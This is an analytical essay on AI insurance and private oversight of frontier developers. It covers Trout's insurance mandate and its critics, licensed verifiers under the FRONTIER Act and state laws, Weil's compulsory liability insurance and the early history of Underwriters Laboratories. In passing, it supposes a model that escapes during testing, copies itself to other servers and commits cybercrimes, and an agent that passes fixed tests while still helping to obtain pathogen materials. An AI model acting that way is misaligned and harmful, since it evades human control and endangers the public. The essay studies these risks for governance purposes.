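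| Safety research is expensive at the outset and rivals can copy it | Pay for research once and apply it to many customers | High |
| Companies race for market share | Set a minimum for all customers, since it doesn't care which of them wins | High |
| One company's disaster damages the whole industry | Police each customer on behalf of the others | High |
| Founders are overconfident, and rare disasters are easy to ignore | Study and price rare losses | High |
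| Governments rescue important industries | Provide private money before public money is needed | Growing, but hard to judge |

Economists call the problem in the first row judgment-proofness, and it is the standard argument for compulsory insurance. Trout's earlier work treated it as the main problem in AI, but he changed his mind after comparing the developers' finances with what insurers can offer. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had assets in the hundreds of billions in 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would not have bankrupted them, though it could have bankrupted several start-ups. But Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and he concludes that other pressures matter more.

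Trout's main candidate is the race for market share. Competition does produce some safety research, because a company that eliminated hallucinations would win customers, but it gives much less reward for work on disasters that may never happen. Trout points to reports of hurried tests for dangerous capabilities and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but the survey result is hard to interpret because researchers in most fields would probably like more money for their own kind of work.

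#### Small product failures and large disasters

Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders, and small, frequent losses from rare ones above $100 million. He expects insurance to do the least good for small losses to customers, because customers can already punish the seller by leaving. For example, a customer whose voice agent keeps inventing refunds can switch to another seller. He expects insurance to do the most good for rare disasters that hurt outsiders, who can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

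Pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance for frequent, minor pollution reduced harm slightly at best and sometimes increased it, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm.

The best case for insurance as a regulator concerns disasters, but AIUC's first policy covers mistakes by customer-service agents, which are mostly small product failures. Trout observed in December 2025 that the new AI policies covered only small and medium-sized product accidents. Trout does allow that insurers can help business customers tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and a certificate from a firm that stands to lose money would be more believable than the seller's word. But this benefit is modest compared with the ambition in the title of the founders' essay.

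#### What makes an insurer try

When companies have a reason to take too little care, insurers can help correct that, but only if they put in the effort. Besides deductibles, monitoring and refusing claims, Trout lists prices set for each company, conditions of cover and advice as tools they can use. Insurers can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Car insurers, for example, founded a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

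An insurer's effort depends largely on how much it could lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Inspecting each customer costs too much when an insurer has thousands of small policies. An insurer can also enter a new market with small limits and learn from the claims, but it cannot learn this way about a catastrophe that might bankrupt it. Trout expects an insurer facing that risk either to study it in advance or to leave the market.

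Who owns the insurer also matters. In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so they gain directly when losses fall and have a reason to watch one another. Nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as private regulators involve mutuals. Specialised insurers owned by outside investors can also do well. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what the inspectors find.

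Yet the accident at Three Mile Island happened while American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plant operators' liability. Afterwards, the operators created an inspection body and a mutual insurer. A company must belong to the inspection body to buy the mutual's policy, and the inspections affect the company's premium. Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals are better at making competitors cooperate. He acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened without the first insurer. A federal regulator could also revoke licences, so the industry's later safety record does not isolate the effect of insurance.

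#### Trout's mandate

Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurer to appear on its own. Overconfident developers tend to buy too little insurance, and existing policies exclude or sharply limit catastrophic losses. He therefore proposes a law that requires frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and leaves routine risks to the market. The law would encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover the few largest developers. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure only itself, because a developer using one would be paying premiums to itself and choosing its own inspector.

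A single insurer for the whole industry could keep the benefits of its safety research, because the companies using the results would be its members. It could also require precautions without risking the loss of members to a cheaper rival. Trout does not expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI that are unrelated to its members' current products.

The proposal has a drawback that Trout's praise for mutuals tends to obscure. If developers own the insurer, they help to choose the people who judge them. They would have a reason to be strict, because they would share the bill for each other's disasters, but they might also share an interest in keeping every member's requirements cheap to meet. A mutual is also very different from a start-up that sells certificates to any company that wants one. Gabriel Weil, another advocate of compulsory cover, has proposed a different mandate that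 starts from the problem of judgment-proof developers, who could not pay the damages they owed.

### The sceptics' objections

Trout takes the term "regulation thesis", meaning the idea that insurers can act as regulators, from two critics of the idea, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They object mainly that most of what insurers do to make customers careful only offsets the carelessness that insurance caused. In the invented example, the developer cut its safety spending from $60 million to $50 million when it bought cover, and a weak insurer got it to raise spending to $55 million. The insurer might call that increase loss prevention, but Abraham and Schwarcz would call it damage control, because the public was safer before the policy existed.

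They apply this reasoning to deductibles, which they regard as the absence of insurance for part of the loss. Trout concedes that they have a point, but replies that a small deductible can change behaviour by more than its size would suggest. That may be true, but it would show only that insurance does less damage than it might, not that the policyholder is more careful than it was without insurance.

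Trout and his critics agree on the choice of baseline, so their remaining dispute is about evidence, and there is some on each side. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia's study of car insurance and traffic deaths, which found strong signs of moral hazard. He also cites Jin and Vasserman, who found that drivers became 30% safer when they let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. But those drivers volunteered, and they were already safer than average. A reckless driver or developer would be less likely to sign up.

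#### Why an insurer may settle for a crude price

Schwarcz has since applied the argument to AI with Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they expect insurers to set premiums by a company's size and industry and to learn little about its safeguards. They think insurers will lack data because companies hide their failures, and because past failures may not resemble future ones. Few insurers employ people who can examine an AI system. Even an insurer with such experts could not be sure what to demand, because there is little agreement on which safeguards work.

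An insurer can remain profitable despite all this. Suppose again that careful customers have expected losses of $20,000 a year and careless ones $100,000, but that this time none can find cheaper cover. If there are equal numbers of each, charging everyone the average of $60,000 covers the expected claims. But a careless customer that improves gets no discount, so the insurer gets the benefit. A technical assessment could separate the two groups, but if it cost $15,000, it would use up a quarter of the premium, and many customers would prefer a rival that sent them a questionnaire instead.

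Cyber insurance developed in much this way. Insurers relied on questionnaires and mostly set prices by revenue and sector. After an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes kept details of an incident out of the record in case plaintiffs used them, so the insurers couldn't learn which safeguards had failed.

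The record is not entirely bad. Tech Policy Press credits nervous cyber insurers with making it normal to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers sometimes require it, but point out that a company can answer "yes" on the form and forget to switch it on for its older accounts. Insurers seem to have spread a simple precaution that was already known to work. AI insurers would also need to find out which precautions work, which is harder.

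Insurers show early signs of the same ignorance about AI. In a survey cited by Trout and colleagues, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they give little reason to think that insurers are well informed about the agents they cover.

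#### Excluding a risk or helping to hide it

For an insurer, excluding a risk is cheaper than studying it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) relays a report that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of carriers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. A company with such an exclusion bears the loss itself, so it still has an incentive to be careful and may even decide not to use an AI agent. But no insurer then has a reason to test that agent or improve the standard, and a company too small to pay for a disaster can go on ignoring the risk.

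A liability insurer can also save money by helping its clients avoid lawsuits. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail. He cites Talesh's research on insurance against employees' discrimination claims, which found that insurers mainly coached employers to avoid lawsuits and did less to improve the workplace. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a lawyer's advice to stop recording safety test results. This would lower the insurer's expected claims without making anyone safer.

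#### Trout's reply

Trout argues that these failures depend on conditions lawmakers can change. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even without proof of negligence, would make hidden records less useful to the defence. A single insurer for catastrophes would not lose customers to a rival with an easier questionnaire. Very large policies would justify the cost of engineers. He also notes that a few major cyber insurers write large policies and invest in detailed models, and that pricing in the cyber market as a whole appears sound.

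Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent but doubt that such prices make anyone safer, so the point about sound pricing does not address their objection. The points about liability, competition and policy size are better, but they are arguments for an arrangement that does not yet exist.

Trout and colleagues recommend testing agents directly, which is a more practical response to the lack of data. These tests improve on a questionnaire because a seller cannot make its agent pass by ticking a box, but the insurer must still be willing to charge different prices for different results.

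Trout finds that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even with poor data, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee these events either. That is a reasonable defence of insurers, but it gives no reason to prefer them to regulators. Schwarcz and Wolff, on the other side of the debate, concede that regulators would also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. They want governments to start with compulsory reports, audits and tests to collect the missing data. Trout and colleagues also want the law to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, so both camps support legislation to make some reporting compulsory.

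### Which premises hold

The premise that an agent's failures cost its seller money holds for broken promises to customers. It is weaker for harm to strangers, because courts and legislatures decide whether the seller must pay, and insurers can't change that.

A firm that pays for failures wants accurate tests if their accuracy saves it more than the tests cost. This is usually true of an insurer that covers one developer for up to $500 million. An insurer with thousands of small policies may do well enough by charging an average price, and a firm that earns a commission and pays no claims may care more about how many policies it sells. A buyer therefore needs to know who bears the losses on a particular policy and how large they could be.

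An insurer's ability to make its customers act on the results depends on its prices and its competitors. AIUC has not shown that a better score earns a lower premium, and a seller that dislikes the requirements can look for cover elsewhere. Insurers can use claims to revise a standard, as the malpractice data show, but they need claims and honest records of what went wrong. AIUC's first announced policy went live only in February 2026, so AIUC has had very few claims to learn from so far, if any.

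The founders' case for preferring insurance to voluntary commitments remains fairly strong after the objections are considered. An insurer can refuse to pay a claim, which gives it leverage over a developer that the developer's own pledge lacks. Their case for preferring insurance to legislation is weaker, because Trout, who has developed the argument most fully, relies on liability law to give insurers a reason to act and on a mandate to make frontier developers buy the insurance.

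## Two rival designs: licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

AIUC's founders present insurance as an alternative to legislation. Others who share their doubts about governments' technical knowledge want laws that make private firms responsible for checking safety. Some would have governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether AI developers achieve the safety outcomes the law requires. The law professor Gabriel Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers who judge their safety pay if they get it wrong. Both proposals apply to model developers, for whom AIUC-1 has no controls.

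### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, developed the IVO idea under the name "regulatory markets". As Weil (2026) summarises it in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Hadfield's proposal would require developers to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments license and hold to account. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, calls his version "private governance" and compares it to bank supervision. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation and promotes it to lawmakers. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

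The argument for this design is that a legislature can decide how much risk the public should bear but is badly placed to decide which tests would show that a model exceeds that level. Developers understand their systems far better than legislators do, and the right test may change with each new model. For example, a law might require developers to ask every model a fixed list of questions about pathogens. A later model might refuse to answer any of them but still, acting as an agent, order the materials to make a pathogen for someone who knew how to ask. If the law states only the required outcome, a verifier can replace the list as soon as it stops being useful.

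Fathom wants several verifiers to compete, so that each has a reason to improve its methods, and wants the government to revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that rules fixed in statute cannot keep up with a technology that is hard to measure and changes fast.

Unlike insurance, the design also doesn't depend on lawsuits, an advantage its supporters could emphasize more. An insurer cares about harm that its client might have to pay for. An IVO can be required to report a danger even when no victim could trace the harm to the developer and win in court, or when the damage would be too large for any insurer to cover.

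### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed version of the design is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require only "very large" frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO, which would continually assess whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A developer is "very large" if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

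The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It also covers models that a company uses only internally.

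The definition of "acceptable" is much looser. Precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion, so on a simple reading a model with $20 billion of anticipated benefits would pass. An IVO that gives extra weight to irreversible disasters might fail the same model, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite answers. The government would set the required outcome, as Hadfield proposes, but the IVO would make the hardest judgement.

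To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan that sets out its tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections, and how it will keep the methods current. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, decides whether the plan is adequate and whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry. A licensed IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the developer and the government at the same time. This makes it harder for the developer to bargain over the findings before the government sees them. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO has seven days to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

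If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), disobeying that order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

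An IVO can lose its licence if the models it verified turn out to carry unacceptable risk, but it keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule is sensible because it rewards an IVO for documenting problems.

But the bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, and the victim must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. If a sloppy test misses a flaw and the model then does $5 billion of damage in a cyberattack, the IVO pays none of it. There is a case for some protection, because one judgment could bankrupt almost any auditor, and few firms would take the work on those terms. But this immunity also protects careless IVOs, so an IVO mainly risks its licence and its reputation.

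The bill has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. Trahan's office told the same outlet that federal rules would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan changed course on 19 November, releasing an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people better than the bill does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January.

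### What the states have enacted

California has an IVO law, SB 813, although Weil wrote on 29 July 2026 that the bill had failed that session. The governor approved it on 9 September as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the state's official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the same date and chapter, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced the signing in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

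The law that passed is much weaker than the bill Weil criticised. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a 2025 version in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to write standards and certify AI systems. According to Weil, developers who met those standards would have received a liability shield. The enacted law gives no shield. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a recognised audit of that system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

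An IVO in California may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. California will therefore have approved verifiers without guaranteed customers, and a developer's main legal reason to hire one will be that doing so gives it some help in court.

Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law, SB 5, on 29 May 2026, according to Mondaq. Weil describes a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The audit firm BABL AI places the pilot in section 33 of SB 5, but Fathom places it in section 47 of a separate bill, HB 5222. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the model.

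Even five verifiers could give Connecticut evidence about whether developers shop for leniency. One sign would be a verifier that passes nearly every applicant and attracts most of the business. To find out, the state would need to collect data on each verifier's pass rate and its customers' later accidents.

### What an auditor would need

A licence is of little use if the licensed firm can't see what it has to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a serious audit of a frontier developer would involve. Supporters of all three designs contributed: Ball, Weil, Bri Treece of Fathom, and Dattani and Trout of AIUC. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

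They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model may behave well in tests even if the company stores it carelessly or lets it work unsupervised on internal projects. Auditors would therefore need to interview staff and have access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions. To protect trade secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

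The paper proposes four levels of assurance, which measure how far an outsider can trust an audit's conclusions. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading developers. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible. So for now, a developer that hid a bad test result might well fool an IVO, and it might also fool an insurer that hired the same experts.

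An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model or the software around it. The paper therefore proposes that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For instance, a finding that a model cannot send email should expire on the day the developer connects the model to an email account.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with power to withdraw accreditation. They call for urgent work on alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors, and an appendix covers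 the risks of that arrangement and possible replacements. Weil treats payment by the audited company as a central flaw in the IVO model.

### Weil's objection to developer-chosen verifiers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own IVO. Weil argues that an IVO that wants repeat business has a strong incentive to grade leniently, and that a developer comparing IVOs will find the one that does. Competition, which is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods, would then reward leniency. He compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could look for the agency most likely to approve them.

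The sums involved make this worse than an ordinary conflict over fees. Suppose a developer can choose among three IVOs. Two would require better containment before release, which would delay a model by three months and cost the developer $500 million in revenue. The third would let the release go ahead, so the developer would gladly pay it more than the others charge. The third IVO could be acting honestly, because the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk leaves room for a lenient judgment.

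Buyers of a voice agent can correct a problem by taking their business elsewhere, but the victims of a rogue model cannot. Weil uses this difference to explain why Underwriters Laboratories can remain trustworthy while taking manufacturers' money, and why an IVO for frontier AI might not.

A liability shield would add to the damage. Developers who can be held liable have a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but a shield would leave them a reason to take only those that earn the certificate.

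### How compulsory insurance would work

Weil would instead require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. The government would set a minimum amount of cover that varied with each developer's circumstances, and would hold insurers to the usual rules on solvency and conduct. The insurer would have its own specialists or an independent evaluator examine the developer. It would then set a premium, write safety conditions into the policy and keep monitoring the developer while the policy ran. If it found weak security during that time, it could require the developer to fix the problem to stay insured.

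Weil's favourite precedent is car insurance. Nearly every American state requires drivers to insure against harm to others, and the insurers' research institute rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians do not choose the car, so drivers alone might not pay for that test. The rating is good evidence that liability insurers will fund research on harm to strangers. But car insurers see enormous numbers of collisions each year, so they can check whether a rating predicts claims, while an insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of clients.

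#### The minimum cover

The minimum matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $5 billion of assets has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $15 billion of harm. Its expected loss is $50 million a year, so it would not spend $80 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk, even though this would prevent an expected $150 million of harm a year. If the law required $15 billion of cover, an accurate premium would be at least $150 million a year, and the start-up would save money by taking the precaution and paying a lower premium.

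A low minimum would not have this effect. With $2 billion of cover, the start-up would pay a premium of about $20 million and still risk its own $5 billion. Its total expected cost would be $70 million, less than the price of the precaution. The amount therefore matters a great deal, but Weil does not propose one. He wants it to cover the "insurable layer", meaning harm that private capital could pay for, and leaves the most extreme disasters to other measures.

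Trout found that the richest developers could already lose far more than commercial insurers can cover, so the minimum alone would do less to change their behaviour. Any improvement would have to come mainly from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

#### Re-underwriting and disclosure

Weil would use annual policies, each covering the developer's operations as a whole, because nobody can sensibly fix a price for several years on a technology that changes within months. He compares this to workers' compensation insurance, where employers pay a premium based on their estimated payroll and the insurer adjusts it to the actual payroll at the end of the year.

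Large changes would trigger re-underwriting, in which the insurer reassesses the risk and may change the price or conditions. Weil lists a new frontier training run, capabilities beyond those the insurer evaluated, and a move to open weights, which means publishing a model's numerical parameters so that others can run it. A developer's January premium might be based on customers reaching its model only through its own servers, where it can block misuse. If the developer published the weights in May, it could no longer block misuse on other people's computers, and the premium would be too low. Routine updates within the range already tested would need no new agreement.

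Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before an accident, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys the model. They would charge more when the evidence is unclear. Weil calls this surcharge a "tax on opacity and misalignment", because a developer could reduce it by letting evaluators see more.

He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. American carriers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, so the duty has a precedent. Disclosure could help the public, who cannot tell from a premium alone whether an insurer was worried about cyberattacks or thought the developer's staff were careless with passwords. The duty would also be stricter than any AIUC has accepted so far.

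### Shopping for a lenient checker

Supporters of IVOs can answer part of Weil's objection. California forbids payment that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act applies the same rule to the separate auditors who check whether developers follow their published safety plans. For IVOs themselves, the Act leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who could also order a second assessment to see whether another team reaches the same findings. These safeguards are useful, but an IVO paid a flat fee still wants the developer to hire it again. Having the government assign the IVO and collect the fee from the developer would address the conflict more directly.

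State lawmakers have noticed the problem too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 2026 panel at which Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his colleagues were considering compulsory audits. They had not yet decided how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Weil's design is open to a version of the same objection, because the developer would choose its insurer. He replies that an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. That is true in the long run, but rare losses may take a very long time to occur. An insurer that mistakes a 1-in-100 annual risk for a 1-in-1,000 risk can undercut its rivals and still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904), by which time the executives who set the price may have collected their bonuses and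 left.

So the threat of claims works best at keeping insurers careful where losses are frequent enough to reveal a bad price within a few years. For rarer losses, Weil's scheme depends on the disclosure duty and solvency supervision, and both require attentive government officials. Even so, a lenient insurer is in a worse position than a lenient IVO, because the insurer has to pay when a loss occurs.

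### The expertise regulators need

Weil's strongest argument against IVOs is that the design needs a government agency that can tell a good verifier from a bad one and resist pressure from powerful companies, even though its supporters say that agencies understand AI too poorly to regulate it. If a government had such an agency, he argues, it would have much less reason to hand the checking to private firms.

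The FRONTIER Act illustrates his point. The Commerce Department would have to find that "every element of the applicant's plan is adequate" before licensing an IVO. To make that finding about a new test for biological weapons capability, an official would already need to know a good deal about such tests. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked at the December panel whether existing agencies have the expertise for AI oversight. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, thought lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure.

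The best reply is that the agency would need some expertise but less than a full regulator, because judging a method usually takes less work than inventing it or applying it to every model. The bill would let the Under Secretary consult panels of experts on particular risks, and a dozen specialists might be able to review five IVOs' methods even if they could not test every frontier model.

Compulsory insurance probably needs less technical knowledge in government than licensing does, but it seems to need more than Weil suggests. He claims that his design would need no expert judgement from the government about which models are safe. But somebody has to decide whether a developer's minimum cover is $2 billion or $15 billion, and the right answer depends on how much harm its models could do. Solvency supervisors also can't tell whether an insurer has enough capital behind a $10 billion AI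 policy without some view of how likely it is to pay out. They could avoid that question by making the insurer hold or reinsure the full $10 billion, but the cover would then be very expensive.

### Pricing without a claims record

The main objection to compulsory insurance is that nobody knows how to price it. Frontier developers have no history of large insured losses, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to fall back on crude measures such as a company's size.

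Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide coverage, and can charge more where evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of losses, and sold cyber insurance while they were still gathering data. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act led to insurance pools for nuclear reactors that had never had a meltdown.

These examples show that insurers will sell cover without good data. They are weaker evidence that the price of cover will make anyone safer. A satellite's value caps what its owner can lose, whereas an AI developer's liability has no such cap below the policy limit. Many early cyber insurance premiums turned out to be far too low.

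A cautious price can also fail to reward care. Suppose two developers have expected losses of $20 million and $100 million a year, and an insurer is so uncertain that it charges each of them $150 million. The price protects the insurer, but the more careful developer pays no less than the other. Weil answers that the careful developer could earn a discount by opening itself to evaluators. That works if the insurer's experts can tell from the evidence which developer is safer, but the best audits now available still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

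IVOs avoid the pricing problem because they do not have to quantify the risk. But an IVO that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe will still struggle to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk.

### Political feasibility

Licensed verification is well ahead of compulsory insurance in legislatures. California has enacted a voluntary version, Connecticut has a pilot, and the federal bill has sponsors from both parties. None of these laws and bills follows Weil in putting the verifier's capital at risk for its errors, and the FRONTIER Act does the opposite by granting immunity.

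Weil considers this an opportunity. The federal bill already provides for licensed verifiers, audit duties and government oversight, so Congress could add an insurance requirement by amendment. Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already must show that they can pay for harm they might cause. He adds that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums, and that a developer too dangerous to insure at a price it can afford should slow down.

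The politics have changed since he wrote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and that voters seemed to want action on AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That description does not include insurance. At the December panel, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that one would. An insurance mandate would need the same votes as an audit bill and would probably face more opposition from developers because it would cost them more.

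Government purchasing offers an easier route. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. A government could write this requirement into its contracts, and insurers would gain some experience before any legislature decided whether to extend it to everyone.

### The three designs compared

The two designs could also be combined. Weil says an insurer could contract the evaluation out to an independent firm, and a licensed IVO would be an obvious candidate. The IVO would then want to please a client that loses money when the IVO misses something. That incentive would help even if the IVO kept its immunity, because an insurer that lost money on a bad assessment would be unlikely to hire the same IVO again.

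In all three designs, the company being checked pays for the checking, either directly or through a premium. The designs differ in whether that company also picks the checker and in who pays after a mistake. The bundle column describes AIUC, the licensed-verifier column follows the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and the last column follows Weil.

| | The bundle | Licensed verifiers | Compulsory insurance |
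|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | AIUC | Government sets the outcome; each IVO proposes its own tests and methods | Government sets the minimum cover; the insurer writes safety conditions into the policy |
| Who picks the checker | The seller chooses to apply to AIUC, and presumably picks an auditor from those AIUC accredits | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | The developer picks the insurer; the insurer picks any outside evaluator |
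| Who pays the checker | Presumably the seller | The developer | The insurer, out of the developer's premium |
| Who loses when the checker errs | The carrier, if there is a policy; AIUC may lose commission, business and reputation | The developer and the victims; the IVO may lose its licence but is immune from most lawsuits | The insurer, up to the policy limit; the developer and the victims above it |

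## What the history of Underwriters Laboratories shows

AIUC's founders cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL) as a model for joining standards, testing and insurance. Weil draws a different lesson, arguing that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers whose money was at risk. UL has tested products since 1894, and its funding, management and legal form have all changed since then, so either reading could be right about some years and wrong about others.

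### From the Chicago fair to the first label

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, was an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers. He urged the Board to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the Board refused. In 1893 he went to Chicago, where insurers were worried about the World's Columbian Exposition. Its builders had run miles of untried wiring through halls of jute and plaster, and the insurers had considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, the insurers wrote the policies at least partly because of Merrill's inspections.

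Merrill then won backing for his laboratory from two insurers' associations, the Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us*. The authorised history also lists some makers of electrical equipment among the backers, so companies whose products UL would judge supported it from the start. Merrill had one helper, a clerk and about $350 of equipment in a room above a fire patrol's horses, according to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923). That book, which UL copyrighted, is an admirer's account, but it is specific about dates and sums.

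On 24 March 1894 Merrill signed his first test report, on an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and non-absorbent. He accepted the first claim and rejected the second. The following year his team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 per test.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute. In 1901 Merrill incorporated the laboratory under a charter that let it make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers. In 1903 the National Board gave enough money for a site and a fireproof building. That year UL also published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, after nine years of testing products. AIUC, by contrast, published its standard before it had much of a record to learn from.

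UL introduced its label in 1906. Until then, a favourable report applied only to the samples a manufacturer had sent in. To use the label, the manufacturer also had to let UL's inspectors into its factories. Brearley describes a company that used the label service in twelve plants. Its owner thought the visits unnecessary because his own rules were stricter than UL's. The inspectors found that some plants ignored his test methods and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. It took him three years to fix everything. Brearley tells this story to promote the label, but testing samples alone might never have exposed the problem.

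### Who paid and who was in charge

Manufacturers were paying for tests before the insurers' subsidy ended, and they owed the fee whether the product passed or failed. In 1916, a test took a month on average and about half of the products passed, so the fees had evidently not made UL very lenient. UL also prided itself on not consulting for manufacturers whose products had failed, whereas AIUC helps companies fill gaps before it tests their agents.

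UL and the National Board separated their finances in 1917. Letters quoted in the authorised history show that C. F. Shallcross of the National Board wanted to keep the Board out of lawsuits and controversies, such as those over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill wanted UL to be free of what outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. He praised the insurers for contributing a quarter of a million dollars, which would average less than $11,000 a year from 1894. But he objected to press notices about the National Board's "large annual contributions", because UL's published accounts did not show such contributions. Fees probably already covered most of UL's costs.

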